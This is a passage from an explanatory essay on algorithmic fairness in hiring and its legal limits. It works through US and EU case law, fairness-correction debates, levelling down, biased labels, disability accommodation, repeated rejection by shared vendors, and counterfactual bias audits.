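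The Supreme Court has taken a case that bears on that question. Montgomery County, Maryland, has four selective middle-school programmes. After a consultant reported large racial disparities in 2016, the county began to compare pupils with others from schools with similar poverty levels and to consider whether a pupil had equally able classmates. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the share of Asian American pupils, who were concentrated in richer schools, then fell.

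During the pandemic the county replaced this system with a lottery, open to pupils who score at or above the 85th percentile among pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. The Association for Education Fairness, a parents' group suing over the change, states in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that a pupil at one of the richest schools needs a maths score at the 93rd percentile of the whole district, compared with the 60th at one of the poorest. The rule doesn't mention race, but the parents allege that the county designed it to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. The Montgomery County Board of Education replies in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the pandemic made the old in-person exam impossible, that the lottery is random, and that the parents have alleged no facts showing that anyone adopted it for a racial purpose.

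In February 2026, the federal appeals court in Richmond ruled against parents who had challenged a county's school admissions policy as discriminatory, because Asian American pupils' share of admissions was not below their share of applicants. On October 19, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) to decide whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as discriminatory must show such a shortfall. Appeals courts in Boston and Richmond require it, while those in New York and Philadelphia do not.

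The Richmond court's test is a one-sided version of demographic parity. Claimants usually rely on parity comparisons to show discrimination, but here a public body is using one as a defence. The parents object that this lets a government set a racial target, meet it and avoid any inquiry into its motives.

Suppose a city government uses the hiring tool from the running example and adopts the second model to narrow the gap. Group A makes up 60% of applicants. Its share of interviews falls from 72% under the old model to 66% under the new one, which is still higher than its share of applicants. Under the Richmond court's test, a constitutional claim by someone from A would fail for that reason. If the Supreme Court rejects that test, a court could ask why the city changed models, and emails about impact ratios might become the main evidence.

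A ruling for the parents would not establish that the city did anything wrong. The civil rights group PRRAC (2026) notes that lower courts could still uphold policies like Montgomery County's, though it fears that the justices will go beyond the question they agreed to decide. The direct effect on private employers would probably be small, because someone who alleges disparate treatment under Title VII does not have to show that their group did badly overall. But Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the case could affect disparate impact law in employment.

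The larger question is whether wanting to narrow a gap is itself a discriminatory purpose. In 2021 the trial judge found it plausible that the county's earlier policy had such a purpose, reasoning that raising some groups' share of places necessarily lowers others'. If higher courts accepted that reasoning as a general rule, then wherever the number of places is fixed, almost any model that a public body chose because it produced a smaller gap would be suspect.

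### Positive action in the European Union

EU law uses the term *positive action* for measures that help a disadvantaged group, from outreach to quotas. The equality directives allow member states to adopt such measures but do not require them, so a private employer's freedom to act depends partly on national law. The European Court of Justice has set the limits in cases about women's employment:

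- *Kalanke* (1995): Bremen automatically preferred an equally qualified woman wherever women were under-represented. The Court found this unlawful.
- *Marschall* (1997): a German state had a similar rule for promoting teachers, but reasons specific to an individual man could override it. The Court accepted the rule because of this *saving clause*.
- *Badeck* (2000): the Court accepted reserved training places for women, and guaranteed interviews for qualified women in sectors where they were under-represented.
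- *Abrahamsson* (2000): a Swedish rule allowed a university to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. The Court found this unlawful.

*Badeck* is closest to the running example because the tool awards interviews, not jobs. If group B were women, and women were under-represented in that line of work, the company might be able to interview every woman who met the job's requirements. In the hypothetical figures, that would add 75 interviews without taking any from men. The argument is weaker if the company keeps to 100 interviews, because each additional woman would then displace a man.

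### Poe's argument and the replies

Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, argues that many hiring systems corrected for fairness are unlawful. If two groups have different base rates, a correction that removes the gap must overrate some applicants and underrate others because of their group. The preference is automatic, as in *Kalanke*. Poe argues that a saving clause like the one in *Marschall* could not make it lawful, because the clause requires an objective comparison of the candidates and the model has already distorted their scores.

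Poe extends this argument to equalized odds and predictive parity, but it does not always hold for predictive parity. An accurate model whose scores mean the same thing in both groups may come close to predictive parity without any correction.

*The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Poe and El Mestari, 2024) compares correcting a model to satisfy demographic parity to using a quota. But it distinguishes preferential treatment from "soft" positive action, which includes outreach, impact assessments and voluntarily removing criteria that have a disparate impact. There is therefore little dispute about recruiting more widely or dropping weak proxies.

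Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) give the main reply in *The Neutrality Fallacy*. They agree that group-specific thresholds and parity constraints would mostly fail the Court's test for positive action, but they argue that many corrections are not positive action, because the system was never neutral. If managers underrated members of group B, a model trained on their ratings repeats the discrimination, and training it on better labels stops this. The same applies when a model is less accurate for a minority because the training data has few examples from that group. Giving those examples more weight may improve accuracy for the minority without reducing it for anyone else, although it can also distort the scores if base rates differ.

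Weerts and colleagues apply this defence only to some corrections. A parity constraint doesn't identify which members of B the managers underrated, or how much of the gap comes from the managers' bias, so it may overcorrect and become preferential treatment of B. They think changing what the model predicts is more promising.

They also describe a tie-break that might be lawful as positive action. The employer would treat candidates whose scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05 as equally qualified, and prefer the under-represented group among them. If places 90 to 121 in the running example fell within such a band, this could produce the same seven swaps. A person would have to review each case and have real authority to reverse the decision. Someone would also have to justify the width of the band, since a judge can't easily tell whether a candidate who scores 0.92 is really better than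 one who scores 0.90. Section 159 of Britain's Equality Act allows a similar tie-break in recruitment, but not a policy of automatic preference.

A Dutch case supports the view that correcting a disparity can be a duty. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute decided that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. The adjustment resembles equal exposure in a ranking. But a dating app doesn't assess qualifications, so the decision gives only limited support for adjusting a ranking of job applicants in the same way.

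### Whether a correction is a preference

A broader dispute about disparate impact itself underlies these cases. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in Ricci that impact liability pushes employers to examine racial outcomes and make decisions because of them. President Trump took the same view in an April 2025 order. He extended it to AI in a December 2025 order, warning that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. He also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" conflict with federal law.

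New Haven's decision to discard a carefully designed exam after seeing who had passed is evidence for this concern. But the ban on disparate treatment also creates pressure, as Black and colleagues found among lenders that keep demographic data from their own modellers.

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that affirmative action is the wrong starting point. Starting there means assuming that taking race into account to prevent bias against Black people discriminates against white people, which imposes a heavy burden of justification. It also means treating the uncorrected algorithm as a neutral measure of merit, even though its creators chose the data, the target and the inputs. Kim argues that preventing bias takes away nothing the favoured group was entitled to.

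In Griggs, for example, removing Duke Power's diploma rule would have opened jobs to many white men as well as Black men, because 66% of white men in North Carolina had no high school diploma in 1960. Removing the rule is therefore hard to describe as a racial preference.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a more direct use of group membership. As Weerts and colleagues report, she argues that if an input predicts well for one group but not another, a model may use it only for the first. Suppose career breaks predict poor performance among men but not among women. Ignoring them for women would make the scores more accurate. But a man with a career break would then score lower than a woman with the same résumé, and the wording of Title VII's ban on adjusting scores has no exception for accuracy.

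Whether the seven swaps in the running example are a preference depends largely on what the scores measure. If the scores predict good work equally well for both groups, the seven people from A had the stronger claim to an interview. If biased ratings pushed members of B down the list, some of the seven from A were selected only because of that bias. The impact ratio is 0.58 in both cases, so the company needs evidence about whether its labels are biased. Even if they are, an American employer would face less legal risk by correcting the labels and retraining the model before the next vacancy than by swapping seven names on the current list.

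## What group metrics leave undetected

Regulators and courts usually say that discrimination law aims to give individuals an equal chance to compete, remove arbitrary barriers, and provide redress to anyone a barrier harms. A system can satisfy a group metric and still fail to meet any of these aims.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is the leading case on the difference. Four Black employees of a state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years, but failed the written exam they had to pass to keep their posts. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates from those who had passed. Overall, 22.9% of Black candidates and 13.5% of white candidates were promoted, a ratio of 1.7 in favour of Black candidates.

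The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The Court disagreed 5–4, holding that Title VII protects the individual employee and that an employer can't make up for an unjustified exam by treating other members of the same group well. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that claimants who use group figures to prove their case cannot stop the employer from using them in its defence.

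Separate selection rates for each stage would expose a barrier like this exam, but they don't help when no stage shows a gap.

### Arbitrary rules that burden every group alike

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes a test of Retorio, a tool that assesses job candidates from video. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face, the same video scored much higher.

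Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply through such a tool, and half of each group sit in front of a bookshelf. The tool selects for interview 16% of those with a bookshelf and 4% of those without. That is 50 people from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00. Applicants without a bookshelf are a quarter as likely to be selected as those with one, for a reason unrelated to the job. Disparate impact law provides them no remedy, because neither group was selected at a lower rate.

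*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) objects that fairness evaluations often assume the tool is competent. Vendors of these hiring tools advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether the tools predict job performance. The tools are most common in hiring for retail and call centres, so the burden falls mainly on lower-income people. Comparing applicants for one such job with each other won't show this.

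### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. In the running example, the hiring tool selected 72 of 600 applicants from group A and 28 of 400 from group B for interviews. If the company cut A's interviews to 42, both selection rates would be 7% and demographic parity would hold, even though 30 people from A would lose interviews and nobody from B would gain one.

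If a metric measures only how a benefit is distributed between groups, taking the benefit away from one group counts as much as extending it to another. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes this problem to the way researchers define fairness. A company with 100 interviews to fill has little reason to equalise groups by offering fewer interviews. The risk is greater where the total isn't fixed, as with loan approvals, advertising or a model's accuracy.

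Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found the effect in four prediction tasks based on American census surveys. One correction Tomar tested gives each group its own thresholds so that equalized odds holds. It can use only error rates that the model can achieve for every group, so the group the model predicts worst sets the limit for everyone. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives qualified and unqualified people equal weight, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points, respectively.

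When the correction narrowed a race or sex gap, accuracy stayed within one point of the original in only 1.7% of cases. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have recorded an improvement, even though a careful auditor would have rejected most of these models.

Corrections can also increase the disparity they are meant to reduce. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that a threshold correction reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially large, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it was already small. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to correct a model whose disparity is already small.

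The settlement over Meta's housing advertisements had a similar effect. Meta's system narrows the disparity by raising or lowering an advertiser's bid for particular viewers. Imana and colleagues found higher costs, which means a fixed budget reaches fewer people. The outside reviewer that checks compliance gets no cost data and runs no test advertisements, so its reports can't show this loss of reach.

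### Labels that carry past discrimination

Biased outcome records, or *labels*, can make a biased tool look fair, as with the managers' ratings. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an algorithm that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted the cost of their treatment instead of their need, so fewer Black patients got the support they needed.

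*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading a test against biased labels can be. It uses data from an *audit study*, an experiment in which researchers send employers fictitious applications. The researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, for work in sales, administration, cleaning and security. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the résumés showed comparable skills and experience, the researchers could attribute the difference to age.

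Sariola and colleagues then trained models to predict the callbacks, as an employer might do to automate its past decisions. They applied a common correction, which is to delete older applicants without a callback from the training data, at random, until both age groups have the same callback rate. With these figures, that means deleting about 29% of those applicants.

To test the result, they compared false positive rates twice, once with the employers' original labels and once with repaired ones. The false positive rate here is the share of people without a callback in the data whom the model would call back. To repair the labels, they estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback, then withdrew callbacks from younger applicants and gave them to older ones until the rates were equal. The table shows the results for a random forest.

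| Training data | Labels in the test | Younger rate minus older rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Rebalanced | Original | −3.1 points |
| Rebalanced | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

Rebalancing seemed to have made the model slightly favour older applicants when it was evaluated with the original labels, but evaluation with the repaired labels showed that the bias against them was intact. The remaining gap was 9.5 points for a neural network.

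A small example from the same paper shows how the reversal happens. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older applicants got no callback, and the model selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, a gap of 10 percentage points. Now suppose 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and 20 of the 100 older ones missed out only because of theirs. The model selects 15 from each set of 20. With correct labels, it wrongly selects 45 of 120 younger applicants (37.5%) and 5 of 80 older ones (6.3%). The gap is now 31 points, although the model's decisions haven't changed.

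The study covers one dataset, and its models predicted callbacks only slightly better than guessing. Nobody knows which applicants would have done good work. The repair relies on the assumption that both age groups deserved equal callback rates, which is reasonable for matched résumés but not for an ordinary pool of applicants. The published pseudocode also seems to give callbacks to the older applicants for whom age mattered least, the opposite of the stated aim.

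The finding counts mainly against metrics that depend on labels, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when the labels are untrustworthy.

### Accommodation for disability

Group metrics compare the results of one procedure applied to everyone. A disabled applicant may instead need a different procedure, such as more time or a test that works with a screen reader. American employers generally must provide these changes if they are reasonable.

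Suppose 100 disabled and 900 other applicants take an online test, and half of each group pass. Two blind applicants score zero because their screen readers can't read the questions. If both had passed, the disabled pass rate would have been 52% instead of 50%. No auditor would notice this difference, because the two groups' pass rates are equal and there is no disparity to explain.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, points out that a test that predicts performance on average may still screen out a disabled person for reasons unrelated to the job. It recommends that audit data reflect reasonable accommodation. To do this, an auditor could check whether applicants can ask for an accommodation, how often the employer agrees, and how those applicants then fare.

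### The same rejection at every employer

Narayanan notes that the metrics are also usually limited to a single decision-making system. But applicants send their résumés to many employers, who may all use the same vendor.

The earlier tool satisfied equalized odds, selecting 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups, and wrongly rejected 150 of 750 qualified people. If ten employers made errors at that rate independently, the chance that all ten would reject a given qualified person would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, they all reject the same 150 people. Each employer's selection rates, error rates and impact ratio are the same in both cases.

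Real employers fall somewhere in between. Human recruiters also tend to reject the same weak résumés, and Workday argues that its customers configure its features separately. Derek Mobley's hundred or more rejections are consistent with an error in a shared model, but they don't prove there was one. A vendor could link each person's applications and report how many qualified people it marked down at every employer they applied to. A single employer can't do this because it sees only the applications sent to it.

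### Bias tests of language models

General-purpose language models are also difficult to assess because the task they are tested on may have little in common with the task they are used for. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* surveys studies in which researchers varied names, race, sex or education. Some tested hiring recommendations, others salary advice, scores or rankings. The survey concludes that these studies address different questions and that none is a "portable fairness certificate".

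One study in the review found that models prefer application text written by a model of the same family. This preference could disadvantage anyone who wrote their own résumé or used a different company's model, and a test that swaps only names would miss it. The employer's instructions, the software that retrieves candidates and the recruiter who reads the output can also change the result. The review therefore recommends auditing each stage, including whether the system retrieved qualified people from each group at similar rates and whether recruiters overrode it at similar rates for each group.

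Even a realistic test may not stay valid. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) treats fairness audits of provider-hosted models as something that can expire. An employer using such a model may not know when the provider has changed it, so it would need to repeat the test regularly and record which version it tested.

### Changing one trait at a time

One proposed complement to group metrics is the counterfactual test, which researchers apply to language models by swapping names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the test's design to experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications under distinctively white or Black names.

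Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies the idea to every decision a tool makes. The audit replaces an applicant's protected traits and known proxies with those of the privileged group, then scores the application again:

Δ = original score − score after the replacement

The audit flags a decision if the second score falls on the other side of the cut-off. Barach tested it on census records, treating a high income as a successful application. It flagged 8.0% of decisions. Rejections that would have been acceptances made up 0.9% of all decisions, and in the other flagged cases the person's traits had helped them. One rejected person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3.

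A rejected applicant could use that result, which no impact ratio provides. The accompanying explanation is less reliable. It attributes the change to sex, age and race, but the effects it lists add up to 21.5 points, while the score moved by 38. Barach calculates these effects with a simplified linear model, which doesn't fully match the real scorer.

Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores shift most on re-scoring finds 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% for a review ordered by group. This comparison is of limited value because the study uses the same re-scoring to define who was harmed, so an auditor with both scores can already list every harmed applicant. Barach trained the audited models and gave them sex and race directly, which few vendors would do.

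Like a name swap, the audit can miss a disparity that comes through a person's other characteristics. In Barach's second dataset, from the COMPAS dispute, Black defendants received the favourable prediction 27 percentage points less often than white defendants, but changing race moved their scores by only 1.2 points on average. Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio only from 0.65 to 0.70.

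### Individual fairness and the weighing of harm

Individual fairness would detect the bookshelf's effect if it used a distance between applicants that ignored furniture, but people would still have to agree on that distance. *I think this is fair* asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-scoring model. They cared about many features that no discrimination law protects, and their thresholds varied but were mostly stricter than the usual ones. This suggests that the public has views a regulator could use, but it does not suggest that people would agree on one distance.

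The randomness that Dwork and colleagues build into decisions might also help with repeated rejection. If ten employers each give a borderline applicant an independent 30% chance of an interview, the applicant has a 97% chance of getting at least one. If a shared vendor draws once and sends all ten the same result, the chance stays at 30%. Both arrangements satisfy individual fairness at each employer, so individual fairness alone doesn't prevent repeated rejection.

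Weighing the harm of each outcome addresses levelling down more directly. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes a framework based on harms instead of equal distribution. Under this framework, the 30 lost interviews would count as a harm with no offsetting benefit. Weighing harms can also expose a harm that remains when error rates are equal. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that no existing tool can identify defendants of any race who are dangerous enough to justify detention before trial.

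Adding up harms requires someone to put a value on each one, and Narayanan warns that this choice can hide political judgements. The total can also hide harm to individuals. In Connecticut v. Teal, the state could have argued that its extra promotions of Black candidates outweighed the harm done by the exam, which is close to the argument the Supreme Court rejected.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

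Rights to notice, explanation and appeal help people who are harmed, whether or not their group fared badly. Narayanan argues that the lack of these rights has caused some of the worst failures, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to accuse families of fraud, often giving them no real chance to appeal, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Advance notice is also the most practical protection for a blind applicant, who can then ask for an accessible test before failing the standard one. Some states now legislate for such rights. Colorado, for example, has imposed duties on notice and appeal.

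These rights cost money because people have to handle the cases, and avoiding that expense is a main reason for automating. Narayanan describes vendors that promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. An appeal may not achieve much if the reviewer defers to the score, as participants in Kyra Wilson's hiring experiment mostly did. An appeal also depends on the applicant suspecting an error, and a person whom ten employers reject with a polite email has little reason to appeal to any of them. A successful appeal changes one decision, while the model goes on making the same mistake.

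### Patterns that appear only in groups

Some discrimination cannot be detected from any single case. In the audit study that Sariola and colleagues used, more than four-fifths of the younger applicants received no reply either, so no older applicant could have inferred age discrimination from silence. The pattern appeared only when researchers compared callback rates across thousands of applications. Barach's audit likewise requires group rates to determine which group is privileged.

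*Teal* depended on group figures too. As Justice Powell rightly said, the four employees proved their claim by counting how many Black and white candidates passed the exam. Without that count, their only evidence would have been their own failing marks. The majority answered by accepting group figures as evidence that the exam was a barrier, but not as a defense for using it.

Narayanan similarly regards the metrics as "at best diagnostics" that can warn of a discriminatory system but should never be constraints it has to satisfy. That is good advice for an employer examining its own tool, but it is harder for a regulator to follow, because the Justice Department needed a number it could hold Meta to. Imana and colleagues' results suggest that a settlement like Meta's should also set a minimum number of people in each group who see the advertisement.
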